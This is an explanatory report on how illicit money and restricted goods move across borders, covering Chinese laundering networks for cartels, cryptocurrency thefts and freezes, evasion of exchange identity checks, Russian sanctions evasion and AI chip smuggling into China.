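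A company with so many customers probably served some militants, but nobody has shown that closing it deprived al-Qaeda of significant funds. The closure harmed Somalis immediately. A mistaken freeze does far more damage when the target is a country's main financial link to the outside world.

### How drug cash meets Chinese savings

Chinese underground banking applies the same principle as hawala on a larger scale. Chinese money laundering networks serve Mexican cartels that have cash in American cities and want pesos in Mexico. They also serve some wealthy Chinese citizens who have yuan in China and want dollars in the United States, because the Chinese government lets each person exchange only about $50,000 a year.

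Suppose a cartel has $100,000 in Chicago. The network takes the cash, and its partners in Mexico almost immediately pay the cartel roughly the same amount in pesos. The network then sells the dollars to a Chinese family that wants to buy a house in California, and the family pays by transferring yuan between two accounts in China. To refill its stock of pesos, the network sells the yuan to importers in Mexico who buy Chinese goods. Value has moved between three countries, but neither the cartel nor the family has made an international transfer.

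Both halves of this business grew partly in response to government controls. Since 2010 Mexico has generally limited dollar cash deposits to $4,000 a month for individuals and $14,000 for businesses in border and tourist areas, which made it harder for cartels to bank their American earnings at home. According to FinCEN, the limits led cartels to seek professional launderers in the United States. China began enforcing its own limits more strictly in 2016, after a surge in money leaving the country, and more people turned to underground bankers.

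The cash in Chicago usually has to enter a bank before the family can buy a house with it. The networks recruit people to deposit it, including Chinese students whose visas restrict them from working. Some of these recruits believe they are only helping other Chinese citizens get dollars.

American banks do notice some of this activity. FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* counts 137,153 reports from 2020 to 2024 that may concern these networks, covering about $312 billion in suspicious transactions. On average that is

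$312 billion ÷ 5 = $62.4 billion a year.

The $62.4 billion figure includes attempted payments, lawful ones and transfers between accounts, so the same dollar can be counted several times. It also includes fraud, human trafficking and savings that people earned honestly but moved out of China illegally, so it overstates the amount of drug money. About a third of the reports mention cash deposits, the form drug money would most often take, and these come to just over $33 billion for the whole period. A few very large reports raise the overall figure, since the average report covers $2.3 million but the median only $86,000.

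The figures don't measure how far laundering depends on Chinese citizens either. FinCEN selected reports that involved Chinese passport holders and contained certain keywords, so it left out networks that used other people and probably included some innocent students. The total could also be too low, because it includes only what banks noticed. FinCEN later asked banks to mark such reports with a special term, and says that by November 2025 it had received over 500 more, which described about $7.1 billion in suspected transactions.

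### Why the fees are so low

FinCEN describes the fee that cartels pay the networks as "nominal" and says that low fees are one reason for the networks' success. Accounts of American investigations commonly mention 1–2%, far below the 10–15% that Colombian traffickers probably paid to bring cash home from the Netherlands, or the median of 8–9% that Shearer cites for professional launderers. These figures come from different cases and routes, and a broker who advertises a low fee can make up for it with a poor exchange rate. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many cartels now pay less.

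A low fee does not prove that the controls have become easy to evade. The networks make most of their money by selling dollars to Chinese buyers at a high price, so these buyers cover much of the cost of getting cash past the banks. Suppose the cartel pays 2% on its $100,000 and the family pays 10% (invented figures). The network collects

$2,000 + $10,000 = $12,000

to pay its couriers and depositors, absorb any seizures and make a profit. If the cartel had to cover all of this alone, it would pay 12%, about as much as the Colombians did. American bank controls may therefore still make laundering expensive, but people in China now pay most of the bill.

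For resource denial, only the share the cartel pays matters. At 1–2%, a group moving $10 million loses only $100,000–200,000. The argument that controls work as a tax on crime is therefore weaker for groups that can use this route, even if banks remain just as strict.

The low price also depends on China's limits on how much money its citizens can move abroad, which American regulators don't control. Stricter limits would tend to lower the price further. If China relaxed the limits, fewer of its citizens would pay extra for a cartel's dollars, and the networks would have to charge the cartels more.

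## How far can authorities stop illicit money that moves as cryptocurrency?

Like hawala, a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin lets people pay abroad without a bank. But while hawala brokers keep their records private, every payment in such a cryptocurrency goes into a public ledger called a blockchain, and thousands of computers store identical copies of it. Police can therefore often see exactly where stolen cryptocurrency is, but they may still be unable to take it.

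### What the ledger shows and hides

Holding bitcoin requires a private key, a long secret number. An address derived from the key works like an account number, and anyone who has the key can spend what the address holds. The ledger permanently shows which address paid which, how much and when. It does not show names, and anyone can create a thousand addresses without showing identification. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the features that make cryptocurrency relevant to AI agents.

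Suppose a thief steals 100 bitcoins and splits them between two addresses, and 40 of them later arrive at an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for dollars or other money. The exchange should have a copy of the customer's passport, and the police can ask for it. Investigators can also group addresses that probably belong to the same person. For example, a bitcoin payment that draws on three addresses normally needs the keys to all three, so one person probably controls them. Analytics firms such as Chainalysis and Elliptic map these groups and sell the maps to exchanges and police forces.

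Coins are harder to trace when many people pool them, or when someone swaps them for coins on another blockchain. Each blockchain records only its own half of a swap, so investigators have to match the halves by time and amount. Their conclusions are inferences. The FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) warns that tracing firms' results are hard to compare because the firms classify addresses differently.

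### Who can freeze what?

No company runs the bitcoin ledger, so there is no operator a court can order to reverse a payment. Authorities have to work through cryptocurrency businesses, most importantly exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar.

| What the suspect holds | Who can freeze it |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin or ether in a self-held wallet | Nobody, unless the authorities obtain the private key |
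| A company-issued stablecoin in a self-held wallet | Usually the issuer, which can block the address |
| Any balance at an exchange | The exchange, by its own decision or on a court's order |

A stablecoin issuer can write a freezing function into the program that controls the token, then block an address anywhere in the world without knowing who owns it. Some countries now require such controls. But stablecoins that are backed by cryptocurrency, or that rely on an algorithm to hold their price, may have no central issuer to freeze them.

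Few shops or landlords accept cryptocurrency, so most criminals eventually want to convert it into ordinary money through an exchange. In *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) notes that an exchange cannot pay out dollars or euros on a large scale without a bank. Exchanges in unregulated countries struggle to get reliable banking, which makes them vulnerable to the same pressure as foreign banks that depend on dollar accounts in New York.

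### The theft from Bybit

On 21 February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a large exchange based in Dubai. They had broken into the computer of a developer at the firm that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and altered the software so that the theft looked like a routine transfer, which Bybit's staff approved. Five days later the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Most of the stolen cryptocurrency was ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, which has no issuer. The thieves spread it over about 50 addresses within two hours. The rest consisted of tokens that have issuers, and the thieves hurried to exchange these for ether. One issuer recovered tokens worth more than $40 million before the thieves could exchange them.

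By 4 March, 11 days after the theft, the hackers had turned 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin and spread it across nearly 7,000 wallets. Much of it went through an automated service for swapping coins between blockchains, whose operators did not stop the trades. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running estimates of where the money was.

| Share of the stolen money | 4 March 2025 | 20 March 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
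|---|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 77% | 89% | 69% |
| Trail lost | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Frozen | 3% | 4% | 4% |

The April percentages come to about $960 million traceable, $390 million lost from view and only $54 million frozen, out of a total that Zhou put at $1.4 billion. The share lost from view fell and then rose again, so investigators can recover a lost trail, at least for a while. Two months after the theft, they could still follow more than two-thirds of the money, but almost all of it was in bitcoin, which nobody can freeze in a self-held wallet.

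Before laundering costs, the Bybit theft brought North Korea 60 times as much money as was once frozen in North Korean accounts at Banco Delta Asia.

### The larger theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, within minutes. Two days later the FBI attributed the theft to the same North Korean group that robbed Bybit (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026). The FBI published a list of addresses and asked firms to block payments from them. The request went even to people who run the computers that maintain the ledgers (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

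The authorities and firms had much more success this time. By 22 November they had frozen $2.85 billion, according to Elliptic's tracing, which Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports. That is

$2.85 billion ÷ $6.3 billion = 45%

of the loot, compared with 4% two months after the Bybit theft. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, and $149 million of bitcoin had gone into pooled transactions that hide who paid whom. The FBI has seized more than $1.2 billion, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, though some or all of that may be part of the frozen sum.

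The difference probably largely reflects what the hackers stole and how quickly they could exchange it. Issuers could freeze some of the stolen tokens. According to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026), the hackers had converted about $175 million of the stolen assets into some 2,300 bitcoins by 7 November. This put that portion beyond the issuers' reach. Such a large sum is also harder to exchange without moving prices or attracting attention.

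Even so, if North Korea keeps only the $2.35 billion that was in known wallets in November, it will have gained one and a half times as much from the Binance theft as it took from Bybit.

### How much illicit money moves as cryptocurrency?

Chainalysis estimates that North Korea stole about $2 billion in 2025 and at least $6.75 billion in total by the end of that year. The Binance theft alone raises the total to about $13 billion. North Korea has been able to spend less than it stole.

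The usual estimate for all illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, also from Chainalysis, is $154 billion. The FATF's stablecoin report puts stablecoins at 84% of illicit volume, and illicit payments at less than 1% of all cryptocurrency transactions, according to Poddar's *FATF targets stablecoin wallets* (2026). The high stablecoin share helps enforcement in one respect, because most of this money passes through a form that somebody could freeze.

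Chainalysis counts payments to addresses it has linked to crime, and it keeps linking more of them. It therefore revises old estimates upwards. It first put illicit volume at $24.2 billion for 2023 and later raised this to $46.1 billion. For 2024 it went from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. If the figure for 2025 grows by the same proportion as the one for 2024, it will reach

$154 billion × (57.2 ÷ 40.9) = $215 billion.

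Comparing a new estimate with an old, unrevised one would overstate the growth, but comparing it with a revised one probably understates it. Analytics firms also sell their services to the authorities and to exchanges that fear the authorities, so they profit when customers think the problem is large, though this doesn't prove that they exaggerate. Their method misses drug dealers who buy cryptocurrency with cash and never transact with a known criminal address.

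The $154 billion is also not directly comparable with estimates of criminal proceeds. Much of the increase in 2025 came from sanctioned entities, including users of a token pegged to the Russian rouble, and many of those payments may be for ordinary trade that breaks sanctions. The same money can also be counted more than once as it moves. Even at face value, the total is only about 4% of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's $3.6 trillion figure for criminal proceeds worldwide.

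### Huione and the coin that nobody could freeze

Huione was a Cambodian financial group that ran a payment company and an exchange, and it was linked to an online marketplace where scammers bought services. American authorities found that it laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. Its customers included the organisers of online investment scams, and at least $37 million of the money came from North Korean thefts, according to a July update by the FATF (2026).

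In 2024 a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione. Huione then launched its own dollar-pegged stablecoin and advertised that it could not be frozen. The FATF sees the freeze as a direct cause of the launch, and the advertising supports that view.

A coin like this solves only part of a launderer's problem. It is worth a dollar only while people believe that Huione, or somebody else, will give them a dollar for it, so it still depends on a business with bank accounts and premises. In October 2025 the US Treasury barred American banks from holding accounts for Huione or processing payments that involve it, under the same legal power with which it had threatened Banco Delta Asia 20 years earlier. In December Huione's payment company suspended withdrawals.

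### Tornado Cash and the limits of sanctions

Tornado Cash had no such business behind it. It is a mixer, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that breaks the visible link between sender and recipient. Users paid fixed amounts into a common pool and later withdrew the same amounts to new addresses. If 200 people each deposited ten ether, an observer could not tell from the ledger alone which of them made a given withdrawal. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change or stop the core program.

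The US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was roughly the total that had ever passed through the mixer. Elliptic could link about $1.5 billion of it to crime.

Law-abiding users left, which also made it harder for criminals to hide, because a mixer conceals its users only as well as the size of the crowd allows. The program itself kept running. At the peak of compliance in November 2022, about 79% of new Ethereum blocks, the batches in which the ledger records payments, came through intermediaries that left out Tornado Cash transactions. If each block has a 21% chance of accepting such a payment, the user has to wait for an average of

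1 ÷ 0.21 = 4.8 blocks.

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the wait is about a minute. A ban enforced through block producers would have to cover nearly all of them worldwide to be of much use.

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury with the support of an American exchange, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court agreed with them. The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign persons, but the judges held that a program nobody can own, control or alter is not property. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

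The ruling did not protect its developers. A Dutch court had convicted one of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury found another guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Prosecuting developers may discourage others from writing such programs, but it cannot stop an existing program from running.

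### The seizure of 127,271 bitcoins

Authorities can take self-held bitcoin if they get the keys. American investigators traced bitcoin stolen in 2016 from the exchange Bitfinex and found the keys in a suspect's online storage account. In February 2022 they seized more than 94,000 bitcoins, by then worth $3.6 billion. The ledger still linked the coins to the theft after the thief had held them for over five years.

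In October 2025 American prosecutors accused Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, of running compounds in which trafficked workers were forced to defraud people online. They also asked a court to order the forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion. That is five times what Pol estimates authorities recover from criminals worldwide in a year, so a single case can distort any calculation of the interception rate.

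Chen had personally held the keys to the wallets that contained the coins. The government already controlled the coins when it announced the case, but it didn't explain how it got them. Analysts matched them to a holding that somebody had emptied in late 2020, apparently because its keys were easy to guess. The seizure is therefore weak evidence that police can routinely take bitcoin from a careful owner. Its value is also uncertain. The same bitcoins were worth only $9.7 billion in November 2026, at the price of about $76,000 a coin implied by Elliptic's figures for the Binance loot.

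### Do checks at exchanges change what customers do?

Since 2019 the FATF has asked countries to make exchanges verify customers' identities for transactions of $1,000 or €1,000 and above. Some countries, including the United States and Australia, require checks on every customer. Others had no rules in force by mid-2020. Nershi used these differences to test whether customers change their behaviour to avoid the checks.

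She collected about 150 million trades of bitcoin and ether for ordinary currencies between 1 July and 3 September 2020, directly from the exchanges. Her final sample covers 22 of them. If customers want to avoid a check at $1,000, there should be unusually many trades just below that amount. She estimated how many trades to expect there from the pattern at other amounts, and calculated

b = extra trades in the $100 below the threshold ÷ expected trades per $10 step.

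Suppose the expected number of trades is 100 in each $10 step, or 1,000 between $900 and $1,000, but the actual number in that range is 1,250. The excess is 250 trades, so b = 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5.

At exchanges with a threshold, b was between two and three for most currency pairs and eight for trades of bitcoin into yen. Because the range contains ten steps, these values mean about 20–30% and 80% more trades than expected by Nershi's formula. She describes them instead as two to three and eight times as many trades as expected. The excesses are still statistically clear, though trades of ether into yen showed none below the threshold. There was no significant excess below $1,000 at exchanges that checked everyone or at those that checked nobody.

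The British Virgin Islands introduced a $1,000 threshold on 10 July 2020, in the middle of the study. At exchanges there, the share of trades that fell in the last $10 below the threshold rose by 7.6 percentage points for bitcoin and 3.4 points for ether, compared with unregulated exchanges. Nothing similar happened below $500 or $1,500, so a general preference for round numbers doesn't explain the rise. Nershi doesn't treat this part of the test as definitive, because it covers only two exchanges there and has nine days of data from before the change.

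The data cannot show who avoided the checks, and some customers may have just disliked handing over a passport. Staying below the threshold is also much easier for small criminals than for large ones. Someone with $10,000 could do it with 11 trades, but the Bybit hackers would have needed about 1.5 million.

Exchanges are supposed to notice such patterns even where no fixed rule applies. Because the excess persisted, Nershi concludes that they weren't doing so. Findley and colleagues similarly found, in a test of banks, that they barely distinguished between risky and safe shell companies. In both cases firms followed the fixed rule, if there was one, and made little use of the discretion the rules gave them.

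Checking every customer removes the reason to trade in small amounts. Nershi also suggests random checks that become more likely as the amount rises. If each small trade had a 5% chance of a check (an invented figure), a customer who made 100 of them would escape with a probability of only

0.95^100 = 0.6%.

Neither measure would stop a customer from moving to an exchange in another country.

### The FATF's review of crypto hubs

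Many countries still lack working rules. By April 2026 assessors had examined 149 jurisdictions against the FATF's standard for cryptocurrency businesses. One complied fully, 34% largely, 43% partly and 22% not at all. The standard includes the "travel rule", which requires an exchange sending cryptocurrency for a customer to pass on the names of the sender and recipient, as banks do with international transfers. Of the 91 jurisdictions that told the FATF they had passed a travel-rule law, 55 had not yet acted to enforce it.

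Passing a law is the easiest step to measure. Gaisina and Finger (2026), in *Anti-money laundering (AML) effectiveness and cryptocurrency regulations*, found that countries' scores on the Basel AML Index improved more when they introduced licensing and anti-money-laundering laws for cryptocurrency than when they enforced them. The index rates countries' risk and does not count crimes, so the result may reflect how the index works more than it reflects changes in laundering.

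Cryptocurrency exchanges can move to another country much more easily than banks can. According to Nershi, Binance claimed to be registered in China, Japan, Malta, Malaysia and the Cayman Islands, one after another, within a few years, apparently in response to new rules. The FATF reports that some offshore exchanges pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed ones, which gives their unchecked clients access to banks. Programs that trade without a company in the middle are even harder to regulate. Only four of 142 jurisdictions require any of these programs to be licensed or registered, and two have licensed or registered one.

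About 97% of the cryptocurrency market is in a group of jurisdictions that the FATF already monitors (FATF, 2026), so it can achieve a lot by concentrating on a few places. In October 2026 it decided to review jurisdictions with important cryptocurrency markets, and it will publish the first results in June 2027 and more in October 2027. It hasn't named the jurisdictions or explained how it will choose them, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). The British Virgin Islands, which is on the grey list, already has instructions to supervise its cryptocurrency firms more closely.

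### Is cryptocurrency easier to police than cash?

The speed and scale of cryptocurrency transfers support the view that cryptocurrency is a gap in the controls. The Dutch cocaine couriers carried about €300,000 each, so moving the money stolen from Bybit in cash would have taken roughly 5,000 trips, each risking arrest at the airport. The hackers needed no couriers and began dispersing the money before anyone could react.

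The opposing view is that cryptocurrency is easier to police than cash. Anyone can look up where a bitcoin was in 2016, but a €500 note leaves no such record. Nor can an issuer cancel a particular banknote remotely. For a fraudster whom the police can reach, a permanent public record of every payment is a serious danger, and it grows as analysts identify more addresses.

The transaction record threatens North Korea much less, because its hackers work for the state and have little reason to fear arrest at home. The FBI named the group responsible for the Bybit theft within five days but could not stop it from robbing Binance. Against such an opponent, tracing helps only if it allows someone to freeze the money before it reaches a form or place that no cooperative party controls. Being shut out of banks also matters less to a state that can steal billions without them. Garantex, a Russian exchange,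 operated under American sanctions for almost three years and closed in March 2025 only after police seized its servers and a stablecoin issuer froze its wallets.

Both views assume that criminals eventually need ordinary money. The FATF has seen cases of criminals buying prohibited goods directly with stablecoins, but it has little data on how common this is. If more suppliers accept such payments, checks at exchanges will catch less, and authorities will depend more on the few companies that can freeze coins.

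## How do sanctioned states buy goods they are barred from buying?

North Korea can steal billions in cryptocurrency, but it still needs physical goods to build a missile. A state under sanctions has to turn its money into machine tools, sensors and microchips, and often only a few companies make the kind it needs. Export controls are meant to stop these purchases by requiring sellers to get a government licence before they ship listed goods to certain countries or customers.

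### How a procurement network works

The factory or laboratory that will use the goods, which export officials call the end user, can't order them in its own name. It buys through a front company, which trades openly to hide who the goods are for. The front company is usually in a transit country that can lawfully receive the goods and doesn't closely check what leaves. A freight agent there sends the goods on with new papers. The seller may not know where they are going, or may avoid finding out. Most of those who help do so for money. *A game of cat and mouse* (2025), a report by the Polish research institute OSW, notes that countries such as Turkey help Russia get round sanctions for profit rather than out of ideology.

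American court records describe one such purchase for Iran's nuclear programme. In 2009 an Iranian buyer asked Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, for pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, made the transducers. The United States required a licence to export them to China and forbade their sale to Iran.

Cheng ordered the sensors through employees of the manufacturer's subsidiary in Shanghai. They got American licences by naming either a front company or a real Chinese customer who never received the goods. The manufacturer shipped the sensors to Shanghai under these licences, and the employees passed them to Cheng, who sent them on to Iran. More than 1,000 sensors left the United States for Iran this way. Cheng pleaded guilty in 2015 and received a nine-year sentence. Prosecutors did not accuse the parent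 company of wrongdoing.

The papers named a plausible customer, so the licence officers had the same problem as a bank that accepts a nominee's passport. Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges by the time American agents arrested the subsidiary's sales manager in 2012. The controls had forced Iran to depend on a few dishonest insiders, but it needed few enough sensors that those insiders could supply them.

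Libya was less successful. Around 2000 it ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan's associates had a factory in Malaysia make many of the parts and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying five containers of these parts, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Inspectors found many centrifuge casings but almost none of the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that enrich the uranium. A centrifuge is useless without its rotor, whereas a launderer who loses a tenth of the money can still use the rest.

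### How far did Russia's imports fall?

Russia needs far more foreign parts than Iran or Libya did. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Japan and others banned exports of many goods with military uses. Their list of "common high priority" items covers the 50 types of product that Russia's arms industry needs most, such as microchips, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

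Direct sales collapsed. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, compared EU exports to Russia with exports of the same goods to other countries and of other goods to Russia. The estimated effect for all sanctioned goods was −1.307 on a logarithmic scale, which means a change of

e^(−1.307) − 1 = −73%.

The fall was 93% for high-priority items. The difference may reflect closer enforcement of the priority list, but the two groups contain different products, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of listing.

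The EU's exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by about $20 billion in 2022, and Ito finds that extra sales from China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea replaced half of the lost trade. In 2023 their extra sales almost matched the EU's further reduction. These figures are changes from the previous year, so much of the 2022 shortfall may have remained.

Russia's imports of the high-priority items alone fell to well under half their earlier level, then partly recovered from late 2022, mainly through China. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a Kyiv School of Economics report (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), finds that China now supplies about 75% of these items, compared with 25–30% before the war. By value, the imports were still below pre-war levels in 2025.

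A study by the Brussels think tank Bruegel found that Russia's technology imports were back at pre-war levels, according to IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*. It tracked where the goods came from:

| Shipped from | Share of imports, 2021 | Share of imports, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
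| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Many of these goods still carry Western brands. Some come from Western companies' factories in third countries, and others pass through traders. Ito found only limited evidence that third countries bought goods from the EU and then sold them to Russia. Most of the replacement trade seems to have come from new suppliers. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues likewise found that Russia often switched brands. Products with trademarks from neutral countries offset 23–40% of the fall in imports of the same products under Western trademarks.

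Russia had the most trouble replacing the most advanced parts. Before the war it bought its integrated circuits mainly from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021, and it apparently stocked up that December by buying $63 million worth. Hong Kong later became the largest source, but Risinger and colleagues report that its sales barely replaced the Dutch ones, and some were probably Western chips sold at a mark-up. Machine tools were the only high-priority group whose imports rose, because Chinese manufacturers could supply them.

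### What happened when Washington threatened India's banks

Secondary sanctions could close a new route quickly. In 2023 Russia bought $1–10 million a month of one group of high-priority electronics from India. Purchases reached $69 million in June 2024. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to India's banking association, warning banks against payments for such goods. Purchases rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

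Risinger and colleagues see the fall in sales as evidence of how powerful the threat was. That is plausible, but sales had doubled before they fell, and the researchers add that Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade. Total sales also didn't collapse, because China, whose large banks are much harder to threaten, remained the main supplier.

### How much more Russia pays

Korhonen and Simola (2025), economists at the Bank of Finland, compared prices before and after the invasion in *From sanctions to price surges*. They found that sanctioned goods became more expensive even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* give detailed figures from the bank's research. *Working Around Sanctions.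 What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French institute CEPII, found a larger rise for a different set of goods. The second edition of Risinger and Hilgenstock's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) compares what Russia pays with what other buyers pay.

| Goods | What the study compares | Extra cost to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods from China (The Moscow Times) | 2024 with 2021 | 87% (9% for other buyers) |
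| Controlled goods from 14 countries (Ukrinform) | 2024 with 2021 | 75% (none for other goods) |
| Strategic products (CEPII) | After sanctions with before | 122% |
| High-priority goods from China (Risinger and Hilgenstock) | Russia with China's other customers, 2025 | About 300% |
| High-priority goods from everywhere (Risinger and Hilgenstock) | Russia with the rest of the world, most of the war | Under 50% |

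The last two rows look contradictory because they use different benchmarks. China may charge its other customers less than the world price, and Russia gets some of the most heavily traded goods from other suppliers at little or no premium. The 300% figure is the least reliable in the table. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods, and Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they average prices and treat outliers.

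Higher prices can make trade look healthier than it is. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the average price roughly doubled:

1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02.

If prices rose by 75% and spending in dollars returned to its pre-war level, Russia would get 57% of the old quantity of parts (1 ÷ 1.75). Russia could therefore still have a large shortage of parts after its spending recovered.

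Most of the extra money seems to go to exporters who know that Russia has few alternatives. CEPII attributes most of the general rise in import prices to larger margins, and only a small part to transport and insurance. But a mark-up does little to stop production of a particular weapon. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $20,000 of imported electronics (invented figures). If those parts triple in price, the missile costs only 4% more. Shortages and delays disrupt production more, because a factory can't finish the missile without the parts.

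### What customs data miss

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so most researchers add up the exports to Russia that other countries report. Those countries have a reason to hide sensitive sales, and the United Arab Emirates publishes no detailed figures. Some researchers used leaked Russian customs records instead, but these are becoming less complete. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that the 2025 records omit about 180 categories of high-tech goods that appeared in earlier years.

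Even complete trade figures would not reveal every diversion. China and Hong Kong buy so many Western chips for their own use that chips diverted to Russia would not show up in the total. A single customs code can also cover both cheap controllers and advanced processors, so an apparent price rise may reflect a change in quality. Customs forms do not show whether a chip ended up in a washing machine or a missile. Investigators learn this by taking apart weapons recovered in Ukraine, and they still find Western components in them.

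### How many AI chips do smugglers get into China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in the three months before the US government relaxed the H20 restriction.

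Researchers disagree on the total number of smuggled chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated its estimate from known cases in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI made its own. The later estimates are in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's computing power relative to Nvidia's H100.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
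|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. For the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors or reporters say went missing, adjusted for false allegations and failed deliveries, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in 2024 (38–150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200–12,000), then added some for buyers who don't use such sellers.

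The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI estimates at 10% to 80%. If investigators found 100,000 smuggled chips, those rates would imply totals of 1 million and 125,000. The known cases are also uncertain. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents (89%) on Epoch AI's list of diverted chips, and neither case is backed by a conviction. The second method and Zakaria's estimate both take their main assumptions from CNAS, so the agreement between the three is weaker confirmation than it appears.

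Trade records can also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, but it could also have innocent causes, since importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries often record where they were sent first.

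### The American prosecutions

Most cases that prosecutors brought in 2025 were small compared with these estimates. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in a case involving 1,776 H100 chips that probably reached China. In November prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 older chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Their front company was Janford Realtor, a Florida business that had never sold any property.

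In a far larger case, prosecutors in early 2026 charged several people who worked for Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They allegedly arranged for $2.5 billion worth of servers to go to a company that had no room to store or use so many. According to the indictment, brokers then sent most of them to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. If the allegations are true, people inside the selling company knew where the goods were going, as the employees in Shanghai did in the Iranian case.

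Buyers inside China have little need to hide, because reselling restricted chips is legal there. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched Chinese government records and identified direct purchases by universities and research institutes as one likely route for these chips.

### What did Nvidia know?

In 2025 Nvidia insisted there was no evidence of its chips being diverted, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026) quotes him in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* and reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

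In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. This leaves open how thoroughly Nvidia checked its buyers. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

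### Can a chip prove where it is?

Nvidia could have counted Megaspeed's chips much sooner if they had reported their own location. The leading proposal is to have a chip answer a signal from a "landmark" server in a known place, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The chip confirms its identity with a secure code, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

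300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,400 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. GPS would be less useful, because its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

The method can confirm that a chip is near the right place, but it can't locate a missing one. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, in a warehouse or switched off, so someone has to check in person. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, therefore recommends combining signals with physical inspections. It concludes that such a system is affordable and would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

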